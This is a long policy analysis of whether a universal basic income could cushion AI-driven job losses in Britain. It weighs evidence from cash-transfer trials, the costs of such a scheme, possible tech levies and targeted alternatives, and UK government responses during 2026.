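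Work that AI can't do at all may not help displaced office workers much either. Niemietz expects the money that AI saves to create jobs in places like restaurants, but British hospitality has been shrinking. Taxes and wages are probably the cause, so the decline doesn't refute his theory. Still, a paralegal who loses her job in Britain in 2026 will find fewer hospitality openings than he imagines, and many of them would pay her much less.

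History is probably a decent guide to the next few years, since most companies are slow to adopt new technology and most jobs include some tasks that AI does badly. It is a much weaker guide to the 2030s, because AI may well be able to learn the new jobs it creates if it keeps improving at its current rate, which none of the five earlier technologies could do. Michael Gapen, Morgan Stanley's chief US economist, treats history as a useful baseline but doesn't rule out that AI "could defy historical precedent".

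### Preparing for losses that outpace new jobs

A government can prepare for large job losses without expecting them. Lord Pitkeathley made roughly this point in the House of Lords on 25 February, when he asked ministers to "stress-test" their assumptions. Bank regulators do this by imagining a severe recession and checking whether each bank would survive it. For jobs, officials might assume that half a million office workers become unemployed within two years, then work out whether Universal Credit could process the claims and how much tax revenue would be lost.

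Pitkeathley supported his request with "estimates of net employment losses of around 8%", according to Parallel Parliament. This was almost certainly the Morgan Stanley figure, and he didn't mention that it covered only certain companies in five industries. The request was still reasonable, because a stress test is supposed to use a bad case. Lord Leong said that Pitkeathley was right to raise his concerns, but did not say whether anyone had run such a test. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones then asked whether the AI Security Institute, a government body set up mainly to study the dangers of advanced AI, had the expertise to assess risks to the economy. Leong replied only that it was well placed to work with the government's new unit on the future of work.

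The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists labour displacement among its critical uncertainties, including whether AI will complement workers or substitute for them. By 29 September, Britain was preparing for the possibility of "unprecedented" job losses from AI, according to *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* (Koopman, 2026).

Eight days earlier, the Labour MP and former Cabinet minister Darren Jones had warned that AI might eliminate jobs faster than new ones appeared, as International Business Times UK reported in *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). He said tax revenue would fall while demand for welfare rose, and that the shock could "crack" the economy and provoke a populist backlash.

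In *A modern Britain*, a lecture given on 30 November, Jones (2026) cited estimates from the Windfall Trust that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, depending on how fast companies adopt it. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known. The cost to the government could reach £50 billion in lost tax and £20 billion in extra welfare spending. Jones also agreed that the new economy would create new jobs, "as it always does", and said that the transition was what mattered. He is therefore closer to Niemietz about the long run than his warnings suggest, and close to Stockwood about the short run.

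He also said that some businesses were thinking of laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience and replacing them with cheaper, younger workers who were better at using AI. He didn't name the businesses, and most of the research finds that young workers are doing worst. But if he is right, experienced workers would lose far more income than younger ones because they earn professional salaries, and they have mortgages to pay.

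If the highest costs correspond to the highest number of workers, the cost per person affected is about £7,100 in lost tax and £2,900 in extra welfare. The welfare figure is well below the basic rate of Universal Credit, which has paid a single person aged 25 or over about £5,100 a year since it rose in April 2026. Many of the seven million would presumably find other work within months or keep their jobs on lower pay. Others, like the paralegal, would have no salary and would not qualify for benefits because their partner earned too much.

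## Whether unconditional payments make people work less

A payment to everyone would reach displaced workers whose partners earn too much for them to claim benefits. It would also reach people who still have jobs, and critics worry that some of them would stop working. Tom Kibasi expressed this fear most bluntly in his prediction about couch potatoes. Niemietz claimed more narrowly in the IEA newsletter that people would keep busy but crowd into fields such as the arts, where few customers will pay for their work.

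If recipients do less paid work and watch more television, Kibasi is right and Niemietz is wrong. Several good trials have measured how much people work when they receive cash. The closest test of what they might do instead of paid work is an Irish scheme for artists.

### How cash affects the choice to work

People with extra income can afford to work less. A cleaner who works six days a week to cover her rent may drop to five if someone gives her £100 a week. Economists call this the income effect. There is a second effect if the payment replaces means-tested benefits. Because it doesn't shrink as earnings rise, people keep more of what they earn from extra work.

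A UBI would combine these effects differently for different people. The woman in the earlier example gets £100 a week in benefits when she has no earnings and loses 55p of it for every pound she earns. If a UBI of £100 a week replaced her benefits, she would be no richer out of work, but she would have more reason to take a job, because earning £100 would leave her with £200 instead of £145.

The redundant paralegal gets no benefits because of her partner's salary. A UBI would give her £100 a week whether or not she worked, so she would gain as much from taking a job as she does now. Only the income effect applies to her, so she might take longer to look for work.

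The taxes that fund a UBI can also reduce people's incentive to work. Suppose a man earns £500 a week, and the government gives him a UBI of £100 a week but raises his tax by 20p in the pound. He pays £100 more in tax, so his income doesn't change. But he now keeps 20p less of each extra pound he earns, so he has less reason to accept overtime.

### Low earners in Texas and Illinois

The best evidence on the income effect comes from the OpenResearch trial in the United States. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month each. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month each. Participants were 21 to 40 years old when they joined, and the $1,000 payments were worth about 40 per cent of their average household income. The organisers tried to prevent participants from losing other benefits, so the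 payments mostly added to what people already had.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked less. About 63 per cent of the control group had a job, and recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have one. Recipients worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, which averaged 30. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a recipient received, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents.

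The 3.9-point fall in employment is less exact than it looks, because it combines two very different results. The gap between the groups was 2.2 points in surveys and 6.6 in employers' records. The online abstract by Vivalt and colleagues gives 4.1. All of these figures show a fall, but none is close to a mass exit from work.

Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement, though some supporters of cash payments hope that people will use the money to hold out for a better job. The researchers could rule out an average wage rise of more than 60 cents an hour.

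They also had participants record their days in a phone app. Leisure increased most, though only modestly, and there was no clear rise in time spent on childcare, caring for others or community activities. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so barely changed. This is a disappointing result for Hutchinson, who expected a UBI to free people for these activities. It doesn't support Niemietz much either, because the largest increase was in leisure rather than in work in overcrowded professions. Kibasi came closest, although 1.4 hours a week is only 12 minutes a day.

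People can reasonably disagree about whether those 12 minutes are a drawback. Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients chose time away from work over more money, so they evidently valued the time. A taxpayer funding the payments might object to recipients working less.

Work seemed to fall more among people in their twenties, people without children and people without a degree. Graduates' wage income rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. That is mildly encouraging for office workers whom AI might displace, but only a fifth of the participants had degrees, and all the participants started with fairly low household incomes.

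### Unemployed people in Finland

Finland's trial mainly tested the effect of the financial reward for working. In January 2017 the government replaced the unemployment benefits of 2,000 randomly chosen people aged 25 to 58, who couldn't refuse to take part, with a tax-free €560 a month for two years. The other 173,222 people in the same position stayed on ordinary benefits and were the control group.

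The payment was roughly what recipients already got after tax, so they were no better off while unemployed. However, they kept all of it if they found work, and they no longer had to look for a job to receive it. When someone took a job at €2,000 a month, tax and lost benefits had previously taken about 66 per cent of the wage on average. The trial cut this to 43 per cent, which raised the gain from taking the job from about €690 a month to about €1,150.

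This large improvement had little effect. In *Removing Welfare Traps*, Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) reported that recipients worked 1.5 days more in 2017 than the control group, which averaged 49 days, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2018 recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group's average of 77, a statistically significant difference. But in January 2018 the government had begun cutting benefits for unemployed people who did too little work or training. This change affected the two groups differently, so it is unclear how much of the 2018 gain came from the basic income. The researchers counted days in employment, so the trial provides little evidence about weekly hours.

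One likely reason for the small effect is that many recipients couldn't get the jobs that would have rewarded them most. A third had only a basic education, and long-term unemployment was common. They needed wages of between €1,700 and €2,500 to gain the full €560 a month from the new rules, and better incentives can't do much for people whom no employer will hire at that wage. A displaced paralegal has more skills, but she could face the same problem if AI has eliminated most of the jobs that use them.

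The trial also offers evidence on whether job-search duties keep unemployed people looking for work. If they do, removing them should have reduced employment, and it didn't. Supporters of unconditional payments can fairly cite this, but the test is weaker than it sounds because many recipients still had reasons to follow the old rules. Forty-two per cent had received more under the old benefit because they had children, and they could claim the difference only by following those rules. People who joined training and work programmes could also get extra money. About two-thirds of recipients still agreed a plan with the employment service in the first year.

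### Single people in Germany

The German trial was smaller and more generous. From June 2021 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 1,580 people who got only small fees for completing surveys. All participants were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month when they joined.

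Employment differed by only 0.3 points between the two groups. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, but this difference was not statistically significant. A few seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work.

Campaigners emphasised this result. *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview published by UBIE, a European network in favour of basic income, quotes Jürgen Schupp, one of the researchers, as saying that recipients neither withdrew from the labour market nor significantly reduced their hours. That is accurate, but with only 107 recipients, a real reduction could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The margin of error on employment was about five percentage points in either direction, which does not rule out a fall as large as the American one. The two estimates for hours, 1.3 and 1.4, are nearly the same.

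The German result is therefore better evidence against many people leaving work than against a few doing so. The trial also couldn't detect the effect on partners that Vivalt and colleagues found, because no participant lived with a partner. Schupp said in the interview that the researchers left out larger households to isolate the effect on individuals.

Unlike the Finns, the participants had also volunteered. More than two million people applied, and about half of those who got the money already supported a UBI, so they may have wanted the trial to go well.

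Recipients did not move towards more pleasant but lower-paid jobs, as Bernhard and colleagues had expected them to. Niemietz predicts a stronger version of this shift. If anything, recipients were slightly more likely to stay with their employer, and they applied for fewer jobs. Self-employment hardly changed.

### Why the results differ

The American and German trials gave people more money without making work pay better. The Finnish trial did make work pay better, but it left unemployed people no richer, so it is not surprising that the results differed. A British UBI would be more like the Finnish trial for someone on Universal Credit and more like the American one for the paralegal, though probably with a smaller payment. The American payment was worth roughly £9,000 a year and the German one more than £12,000, compared with about £5,100 for the basic rate of Universal Credit.

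Recipients in Texas reduced their work considerably more than those in Illinois. Texas had lower living costs, less generous public benefits and faster employment growth, and Vivalt and colleagues couldn't tell which of these was responsible for the difference.

Other American pilots have had more favourable results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. This doesn't cancel out the OpenResearch result, because small pilots give erratic results and many paid less money for less time. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months, which gave people little reason to leave a job.

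*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for cash payments, goes further and argues that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 programmes, but it mixes randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. Participants may well credit the payments for jobs they would have found anyway. In Finland's basic income trial, the share of recipients in work rose from 8 to 18 per cent during the first year, but it rose in the same way in the control group, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

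On this evidence, payments of this size and length do not make people stop working, but they probably do make them work less. The OpenResearch trial, by far the larger of the two that gave people extra money, found a fall in work.

### Artists in Ireland

Niemietz could accept all of this and still worry about a "huge increase" in would-be novelists. Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts comes closest to testing that worry. From 2022 the Irish government paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 (about £280) a week for three years, Copestake reports in District Magazine. That is nearly three times the basic rate of Universal Credit.

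The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*, a summary of the first two years, reports that recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative work than the control group and less time working in other sectors. ArtsHub's *Basic Income for the Arts will rollout permanently in Ireland from 2026* puts the increase at nearly eight hours. Either figure is several times larger than the change in hours in the American and German trials, and Niemietz predicted a shift in this direction.

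He would be less comfortable with what happened to their earnings. Recipients' income from the arts rose by more than €500 a month on average, while their income from other work fell by around €280, so they earned about €220 a month more overall, before counting the payment itself. Some of the extra arts income may have been public money, since artists also live on grants, and some may have come at the expense of artists outside the scheme. If a subsidised painter wins a commission that another painter would have got, the trial shows a gain even though painters as a group earn no more.

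The official cost-benefit analysis is better evidence for Niemietz's argument. In the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million in social and economic benefits*, the consultancy Alma Economics estimates the pilot's net cost at just under €72 million. It values the benefit to audiences at €16.9 million, based on what people would be willing to pay. The largest benefit by far, almost €80 million, is the improvement in the artists' own wellbeing. A scheme that mainly benefits artists, and only secondarily their audiences, is close to what Niemietz meant by a "self-indulgence economy", though someone who thinks the state should pay to make artists happier will consider it a success.

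The Government of Ireland's *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* is limited as a test because the recipients were already artists or creative arts workers. A sculptor who waits tables to pay the rent has probably wanted to quit for years, but most accountants have no similar ambition to pursue. The Irish results show what people with a strong creative ambition do when they get money, but not how many such people there are in the rest of the population. The American and German trials drew on people in all sorts of jobs, and neither found a large shift into new careers. Niemietz is probably right about existing artists but has little evidence for the huge increase.

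ArtsHub reports that Ireland's scheme will be permanent from 2026. The scheme has been unusually popular for a basic income. King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help sectors in crisis* links this popularity to the pandemic, when people came to value the arts more and furlough schemes supported those who couldn't work.

Ireland's payment to people in the arts has nearly the opposite aim to what Stockwood wanted for workers in "industries that go away". The Irish government counts it as a success that recipients stayed in the arts, whereas Stockwood wanted people to retrain and leave their industry. A similar payment to former call-centre staff might just help them wait for jobs that aren't coming back.

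Cash on its own didn't lead to much retraining in the other trials either. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in degrees, though younger recipients may have studied a little more. In Germany, the share of people in training or education was about three percentage points higher among recipients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A permanent payment in a shrinking job market

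All three main trials had an end date, and people who know a payment will stop in three years will hesitate to give up a career. In the OpenResearch trial, the fall in work grew over time, then seemed to shrink as the end approached and recipients looked harder for jobs. This suggests a permanent payment would reduce work more.

Participants in the American trial may still have reacted to the temporary payments much as they would to permanent ones, because they treated the money as ordinary monthly income. In standard economic theory, people spread a temporary windfall over the rest of their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that an average participant, aged 30, should have used only about 10 per cent of the money during the trial and saved the rest. In fact, participants saved almost nothing. Even so, some decisions, such as early retirement, only make sense with a lifelong guarantee,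 and neither the American nor the German trial enrolled anyone over 40.

Alaska makes a lasting payment to almost everyone in the state, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Bernhard and colleagues cite research on the dividend by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, the economist who saw a UBI as a pragmatic response to AI. The research found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, and nobody's taxes went up to pay for it.

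The biggest gap in the evidence is probably that none of the trials raised taxes on the people around the recipients. That means none included anyone like the man on £500 a week who turns down overtime. Verho and colleagues warn that the taxes needed for a national scheme could reduce work among people who already have jobs. They add that the Finnish trial improved incentives to work by more than any realistic national policy could, and still had little effect.

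A national scheme could also change wages. When a few hundred recipients turn down night shifts at a warehouse, the employer hires other people. But if everyone in the country can afford to turn those shifts down, the employer may have to raise pay, which might bring some people back, or buy machines instead. No trial with 107 or even 2,000 recipients can show which would happen.

None of the trials took place in an economy that was losing jobs to AI on a large scale. One possible reason for the bigger fall in Texas is that jobs were plentiful there, so people could leave one and expect to find another. Workers who had seen colleagues lose jobs to software might hold on to their own, with or without a UBI.

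A fall in work would also matter less in that economy. Suppose 100 people in a town want jobs and employers have only 80. If a basic income leads four people to stop looking, employers can still fill all 80 jobs, and the number of people who want a job but can't get one falls from 20 to 16. But if Niemietz is right that new jobs will replace the old ones, employers will need those four people, and the town will produce less without them.

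## What a basic income would cost and what could be done instead

A national scheme would have to raise taxes to fund its payments, which none of the trials did. Some coverage of Stockwood's remarks put the cost at over £200 billion a year. O'Donnell took this figure from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), which researches tax and public spending, but didn't say when or why the institute had produced it.

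### Where the £200 billion comes from

*The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (IFS, 2025), a short article for a magazine read by A-level economics students, estimates that paying every working-age adult the basic rate of Universal Credit, then about £400 a month, would cost more than the entire NHS budget. The article appeared nearly five months before Stockwood's interview and was meant to illustrate the scale of a UBI, not to cost a plan of his.

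Britain had 43.4 million people aged 15 to 64 at the end of 2025, according to *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026) in FRED, an American central bank's database. *Check how Universal Credit has changed in 2026*, from Citizens Advice, shows that the basic rate of Universal Credit for a single person aged 25 or over rose from £400.14 to £424.90 a month in April 2026. Paying the new rate to all 43.4 million people would cost £221 billion a year. The old rate gives £208 billion, so the institute's figure was sound.

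The population figure includes 15- to 17-year-olds and leaves out 65-year-olds, who are still below pension age. Single adults under 25 also get a lower rate of £338.58. Adjusting for all of this lowers the total to about £207 billion.

### Gross cost and net cost

The £221 billion is a gross cost, the total the state would pay out. The net cost is that total minus the benefits a UBI replaces and the money the state taxes back from recipients. For example, the government could pay everyone of working age £5,100 a year and add a new tax of 15p on every pound of income.

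A single man with no job already gets £5,100 a year from the basic rate of Universal Credit. The UBI replaces that money, and he has no income to tax, so his payment has a gross cost of £5,100 and a net cost of zero.

A woman who earns £34,000 gets no benefits. She receives £5,100 and pays £5,100 in new tax, so her payment also has no net cost. These two people account for £10,200 of the gross cost, but neither is richer or poorer.

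Someone with an income of £1 million a year would receive £5,100 and pay £150,000 in new tax. The state would gain £144,900, enough to pay the basic income of 28 other people. But someone with £1 million in wealth might live off savings in a house they own and report very little income. Because the new tax falls on income, they would keep most of their £5,100, even though they would not qualify for Universal Credit.

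The net cost therefore comes from paying people with low incomes who get little or nothing from the existing system, such as the redundant paralegal and the man living off his savings.

The woman on £34,000 would break even, but the tax would give her, like the man on £500 a week, less reason to accept overtime. The IFS concludes that higher taxes would "certainly undo" any improvement in work incentives. That is right about her but too strong as a general claim, because a Universal Credit claimant who now loses 55p of each extra pound would lose only 15p to the new tax.

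Published net costs vary widely. Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, put the net cost of a roughly poverty-level UBI at £45 billion a year, or 2 per cent of national income. Their scheme, which uses figures for 2019–20, would pay £8,040 to each adult and £4,020 to each child, and would add a quarter to the cost of existing benefits. Ryan Bourne costed a larger payment of £19,200 per adult, the yearly amount in a proposed English trial. According to the IEA, he put the gross cost at about £1 trillion and said £600 billion would remain even if the payment replaced all working-age benefits, the state pension and the tax-free allowance.

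Part of the gap comes from the size of the payment, and most of the rest comes from what each calculation subtracts. Widerquist and Arndt also subtract the higher taxes recipients would pay, whereas Bourne's £600 billion is the amount those taxes would still have to raise. Both approaches are legitimate, but neither figure shows how an individual voter's income would change.

The low figure also depends on a high tax rate. Widerquist and Arndt assume that people who gain from the scheme would pay 50p of each pound they earned, so a single adult would break even at about £16,000. The 50p rate is slightly lower than what many people on Universal Credit face, but much higher than the 28p of each extra pound that a part-time worker on £14,000 with no benefits now loses to income tax and national insurance.

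Supporters can make such changes sound small. Big Issue reported around 2022 on proposals with gross costs of £274 billion to £677 billion, which the researchers thought "a few tweaks" to the tax system could cover. These included cutting the tax-free allowance from £12,570 to £750 and adding 3p to income tax rates. Someone earning £35,000 would pay about £3,400 a year in extra tax from those two changes, though the basic income might still leave her better off overall.

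A universal payment looks like poor value for reducing poverty. The Economics Observatory cites a study by the Fraser of Allander Institute, a Scottish economic research centre, which found that a UBI in Scotland would cost £293,000 a year for each child it lifted out of poverty, compared with £10,000 for policies aimed at the poorest families. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a UBI mainly to help poor children. It matters less if the aim is to support displaced workers, many of whom will have had decent salaries and will not be among the poorest families when they lose their jobs.

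### Whether a levy on technology companies could pay

Stockwood's own suggestion was a windfall levy on technology companies. This would spare the woman on £34,000, provided that the levy raised enough.

Britain can generally tax only the profit a company makes from doing business in Britain. An American AI company might train its models in Texas and sell subscriptions to a law firm in Leeds. Its British office could report a small profit for its sales work, while the company reported most of the profit from the subscriptions in America. AI companies also spend so much on chips and data centres that some may have little profit to tax anywhere.

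Britain's digital services tax, an existing 2 per cent charge on large online platforms, avoids these difficulties because it falls on revenue rather than profit. But raising £221 billion at that rate would require £11 trillion of revenue from British users, more than three times what Britain produces in a year. A 20 per cent rate would still require £1.1 trillion.

To fund a UBI, a 25 per cent levy on unusually high profits would need about £880 billion of such profits, all taxable in Britain, which is nearly 30 per cent of national income. No plausible windfall levy could raise enough while AI companies and the economy resemble those of 2026.

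A levy on excess profits could pay for something smaller than a UBI. A 25% levy on £10 billion of excess profits would raise £2.5 billion. That would be enough to give everyone of working age £58 for the year, or to pay about 490,000 displaced workers the basic rate of Universal Credit for a year. The levy also suits temporary help better because unusually high profits tend not to last, while a UBI is supposed to.

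### Nayebi's model of a UBI funded by AI profits

A levy could raise far more if AI did much of the economy's work. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to calculate how capable AI would have to be to fund a basic income. The paper models a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult in the United States, which would cost about 11 per cent of national income.

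The model divides the economy into tasks. Machines do 42 per cent of them, people do the rest, and no new kinds of job appear. As AI gets better at the automated tasks, more of the country's income goes to the owners of the machines. The government takes a share of that income, loses some of it to the cost of running AI, and uses the rest for the UBI. The payment is affordable when

*government's share × proportion left after costs × owners' share of national income*

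comes to at least 11 per cent.

Nayebi sets the government's share at 14.5 per cent, close to the effective rate of American corporation tax. At that share, AI would need to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. If AI starts level with earlier automation in 2025 and its productivity doubles every year, it would be productive enough in about 2028. The date moves to 2031 if productivity doubles every two years, 2038 if it doubles every five years, and 2052 if it doubles every ten.

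These results fail an arithmetic check. In the version where costs take half the money, the government keeps half of 14.5 per cent, or 7.25 per cent, of the owners' income. For that to raise 11 per cent of national income, the owners would have to receive about one and a half times the national income. Even if they received all of it and nobody earned a wage, the government would keep only 7.25 per cent of it. In the model, capital relative to output settles at a fixed level however good AI gets, which lets the owners' share rise past 100 per cent.

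The dates therefore don't show when a UBI could be affordable at existing tax rates. A higher rate makes more sense. If the government took a third of the owners' income and costs again consumed half, the owners would need to receive two-thirds of national income. That is possible, but most people in such an economy would earn very little from work.

Under the model, a UBI would be even harder to fund in Britain, because much of the income from AI would go to companies in America. Nayebi acknowledges that tax avoidance would raise the threshold. He also finds that a UBI becomes affordable sooner if one company or a few dominate AI, since they make larger profits for the government to tax. Stockwood might not want to rely on that, because he feared a "really small cohort" of owners.

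One of Nayebi's ideas for future research is closer to what Stockwood described. A government could predict which occupations AI was about to automate and pay the people in them first. Paralegals, for example, might get the money before they lost their jobs, and nobody would have to prove why a firm had dismissed them. But if the forecast was wrong, the government would pay some workers whose jobs were safe and miss others who had lost theirs.

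### Who the alternatives would pay, when and at what cost

| Policy | Who gets money | When it starts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI at the basic rate of Universal Credit | Every working-age adult | Before anyone loses a job | £221 billion a year gross |
| More generous Universal Credit | People who pass the means test | Usually about five weeks after a claim | £1.9 billion a year for a 4.8 per cent rise |
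| Time-limited support | People who lose their jobs | Soon after redundancy | About £2.5 billion a year for 500,000 people at the basic rate |
| Retraining | Training providers, unless the course includes an allowance | When a course begins | Depends on its length and subject |
| National AI Dividend Fund | The public, through a state-owned fund | After its investments have grown | The money or assets the state puts in |

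Niemietz preferred to fix Universal Credit, which about 6.3 million families receive. One of its problems is that help with council tax is a separate benefit that also shrinks as people earn more. As a result, claimants often lose 64p of an extra pound they earn, and sometimes more than the whole pound, according to the IFS's *Universal credit review* (2026).

Raising the basic rate is expensive for what each person gets. *Reforms to working-age benefits* (Waters, 2025) estimated that the government's planned 4.8 per cent increase would cost £1.9 billion a year by 2029–30 and give 6.9 million people or families an average of £275. People who fail the means test would not receive any of it.

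Changing the means test may be cheaper. *UBI-eh?*, from the Institute for Policy Research (IPR) at the University of Bath, finds that ignoring savings would require almost no increase in income tax. Letting claimants keep 60p of each extra pound, or raising the basic rate to £120 a week, would cost much more. Ignoring savings would help a redundant office worker who had saved for a deposit on a flat, but not the paralegal, whose problem is her partner's salary.

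Time-limited support could help the paralegal if it ignored her partner's earnings. Britain already has a small version, New Style Jobseeker's Allowance, which pays people with a recent record of national insurance contributions for a few months, whatever their partner earns. She could probably claim it, so she wouldn't be left with nothing straight away. A government that wanted to do more to soften job losses could make the allowance larger and pay it for longer, using the forms and officials it already has.

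Such a scheme could pay everyone who was made redundant, without having to establish whether AI took their jobs. Some of the money would go to people who would have found work quickly anyway, but that would waste much less than paying everyone who still has a job. Graduates who had never been hired would miss out and have to rely on Universal Credit.

At £5,100 a year each, supporting 500,000 people for eighteen months would cost about £3.8 billion. Paying twice that rate would cost £7.6 billion and might be enough to cover some mortgages. Comparing these figures with £221 billion overstates the savings from targeting, because most of a UBI would come back in tax. Supporting all seven million workers in the Windfall Trust's highest estimate for a year at the basic rate would cost about £36 billion. Widerquist and Arndt estimated the net cost of a UBI at £45 billion, for a larger payment but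 in older prices. Targeting therefore saves much less money if millions of people lose their jobs than if few do.

The length of the disruption matters too. In one of the government's scenarios for 2030, which Freedman (2026) considers plausible in *What's Plan B?*, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. Many of the others would still be out of work when eighteen months of support ran out. Parliament could extend the support, but after several extensions it would start to look like a permanent income for people without jobs.

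### Retraining and Byrne's fund

Stockwood also suggested retraining. Through its main retraining programme, the AI Skills Boost, the government aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. The programme had reached 1.7 million by 13 July 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Employment* (2026). Meeting the target would mean training about 1.8 million more people a year, which seems achievable.

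Teaching people to use AI mostly helps them keep the jobs they have. A paralegal who learns to write better instructions for a chatbot would still need retraining to become an electrician. During the same Lords debate, a Labour peer mentioned reports that most courses on the government's AI skills hub charged fees and that some were tied to particular products. The minister agreed to look at their quality. Even a good free course doesn't cover living costs, so people with no income may leave it for the first job they find. Training and temporary income therefore work better together.

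Liam Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund would expand the state's existing Sovereign AI fund into a permanent one that takes a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help private companies create wealth. The state has bargaining power because AI companies need electricity, and the grid has offered firms such as Microsoft connection dates as late as 2033. Unlike Oldham's share scheme, the fund would leave ownership with the state.

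Byrne's immediate concern is public consent. He cites a King's College London poll from May in which 65 per cent of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 per cent expected a fair distribution. He wants people to see themselves gain from AI so that businesses adopt it faster. Marinescu, by contrast, hopes that taxing AI would slow its adoption and give workers more time. If Byrne succeeds, more people may need help with job losses, and sooner.

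The idea has unlikely supporters in America. Prospect reports that Donald Trump spoke in June of AI companies "giving back something to the public", a position close to that of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

But a fund would take a long time to pay individuals a meaningful amount. The existing fund has £500 million, according to *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026). If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each person of working age would get 46p a year. To pay everyone the basic rate of Universal Credit, it would need £5.5 trillion. Byrne's fund is a reasonable answer to Stockwood's worry about who owns AI, and it could grow for decades, but it would do little for people made redundant in 2027.

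The best way to "soft-land" people who lose their jobs is to offer them all time-limited support combined with proper retraining. This support starts when people need it, costs little if the disruption is small, and ends when they find work. Reforming Universal Credit would help those who need support for longer. A UBI becomes a stronger option if job losses are so widespread that a separate scheme for the unemployed would save little money by comparison, or so lasting that retraining doesn't lead to work. The evidence from Britain by late 2026 doesn't show either.

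### What the government has done since the remarks

Ministers have mostly answered questions about displaced workers by pointing to research and training. On 29 January, as Stockwood's interview spread, a parliamentarian asked what plans the government had to support workers affected by technological change. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied two weeks later that a new Future of Work Unit in the technology department would analyse AI's effects and coordinate practical help. She also cited the AI training target.

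On 3 March, ministers faced a more specific question about what consideration they had given to "transitional income support or retraining mechanisms", which is close to what Stockwood had proposed. In her reply on 19 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2026), Lloyd again pointed to the training programme and to the unit, by then called the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which she said would advise on when to introduce new policies. That doesn't rule out income support, but it postpones the decision until there is more evidence, and a new benefit can take years to set up.

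The government then created an AI Economics Institute to build on the unit's work. Its task is to find out which industries and groups AI is affecting, so that ministers can decide what to do. Burnham's government disbanded the technology department in July (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*) but kept the institute. The autumn Budget gave the institute £23 million.

On 8 September the DWP minister Andrew Western answered a question about reducing the risks of job displacement. He listed measures including the institute, AI training, apprenticeships and work placements, but no payment to people who lose their jobs (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). On 16 November he said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). The department was monitoring what might happen to entry-level jobs.

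On 26 October Stephen Timms told a Conservative MP that the DWP had not modelled how AI might affect the number of people claiming Universal Credit up to 2029–30, according to UK Parliament's website. This is hard to defend, given that Lord Pitkeathley had asked for a stress test in February and the government was reportedly making contingency plans for unprecedented job losses by late September. A rough model would cost very little, and without one ministers can't say whether the existing safety net could cope.

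### Burnham's ten-year plan

The next chance to change policy is the ten-year plan that Burnham promised when he became prime minister. On 11 November he told MPs he would present it before Parliament's Christmas break. Reports suggest it will have a section on AI, and Burnham has indicated that it will cover welfare, according to Gopal (2026) in *The Lead Untangles*. He has spoken of changing who is eligible for benefits and spending more on helping people back to work, which sounds much more like conditional support than a UBI.

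Burnham's recent statements on AI have focused on safety. On 30 November he gave a Commons committee four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on AI developers, and using AI for good (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). None concerns the incomes of people who lose their jobs. He also admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now relieved that he did so.

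The same day, former technology secretary Liz Kendall wrote that AI had not been a top priority for the government so far, and that its effect on jobs was arguably a more immediate concern than the danger to human existence. She wanted AI included in every part of the ten-year plan. In January, while still technology secretary, she had promised not to leave people to cope alone.

By 8 December the plan had not appeared, and officials were reportedly in a "last minute scramble" to add AI policies to it. Freedman, who writes about British politics and policy, noted that Alan Milburn assumes in his work on youth unemployment that plenty of jobs will be available. Milburn accepts that AI could change this, but has no "Plan B" if it does.
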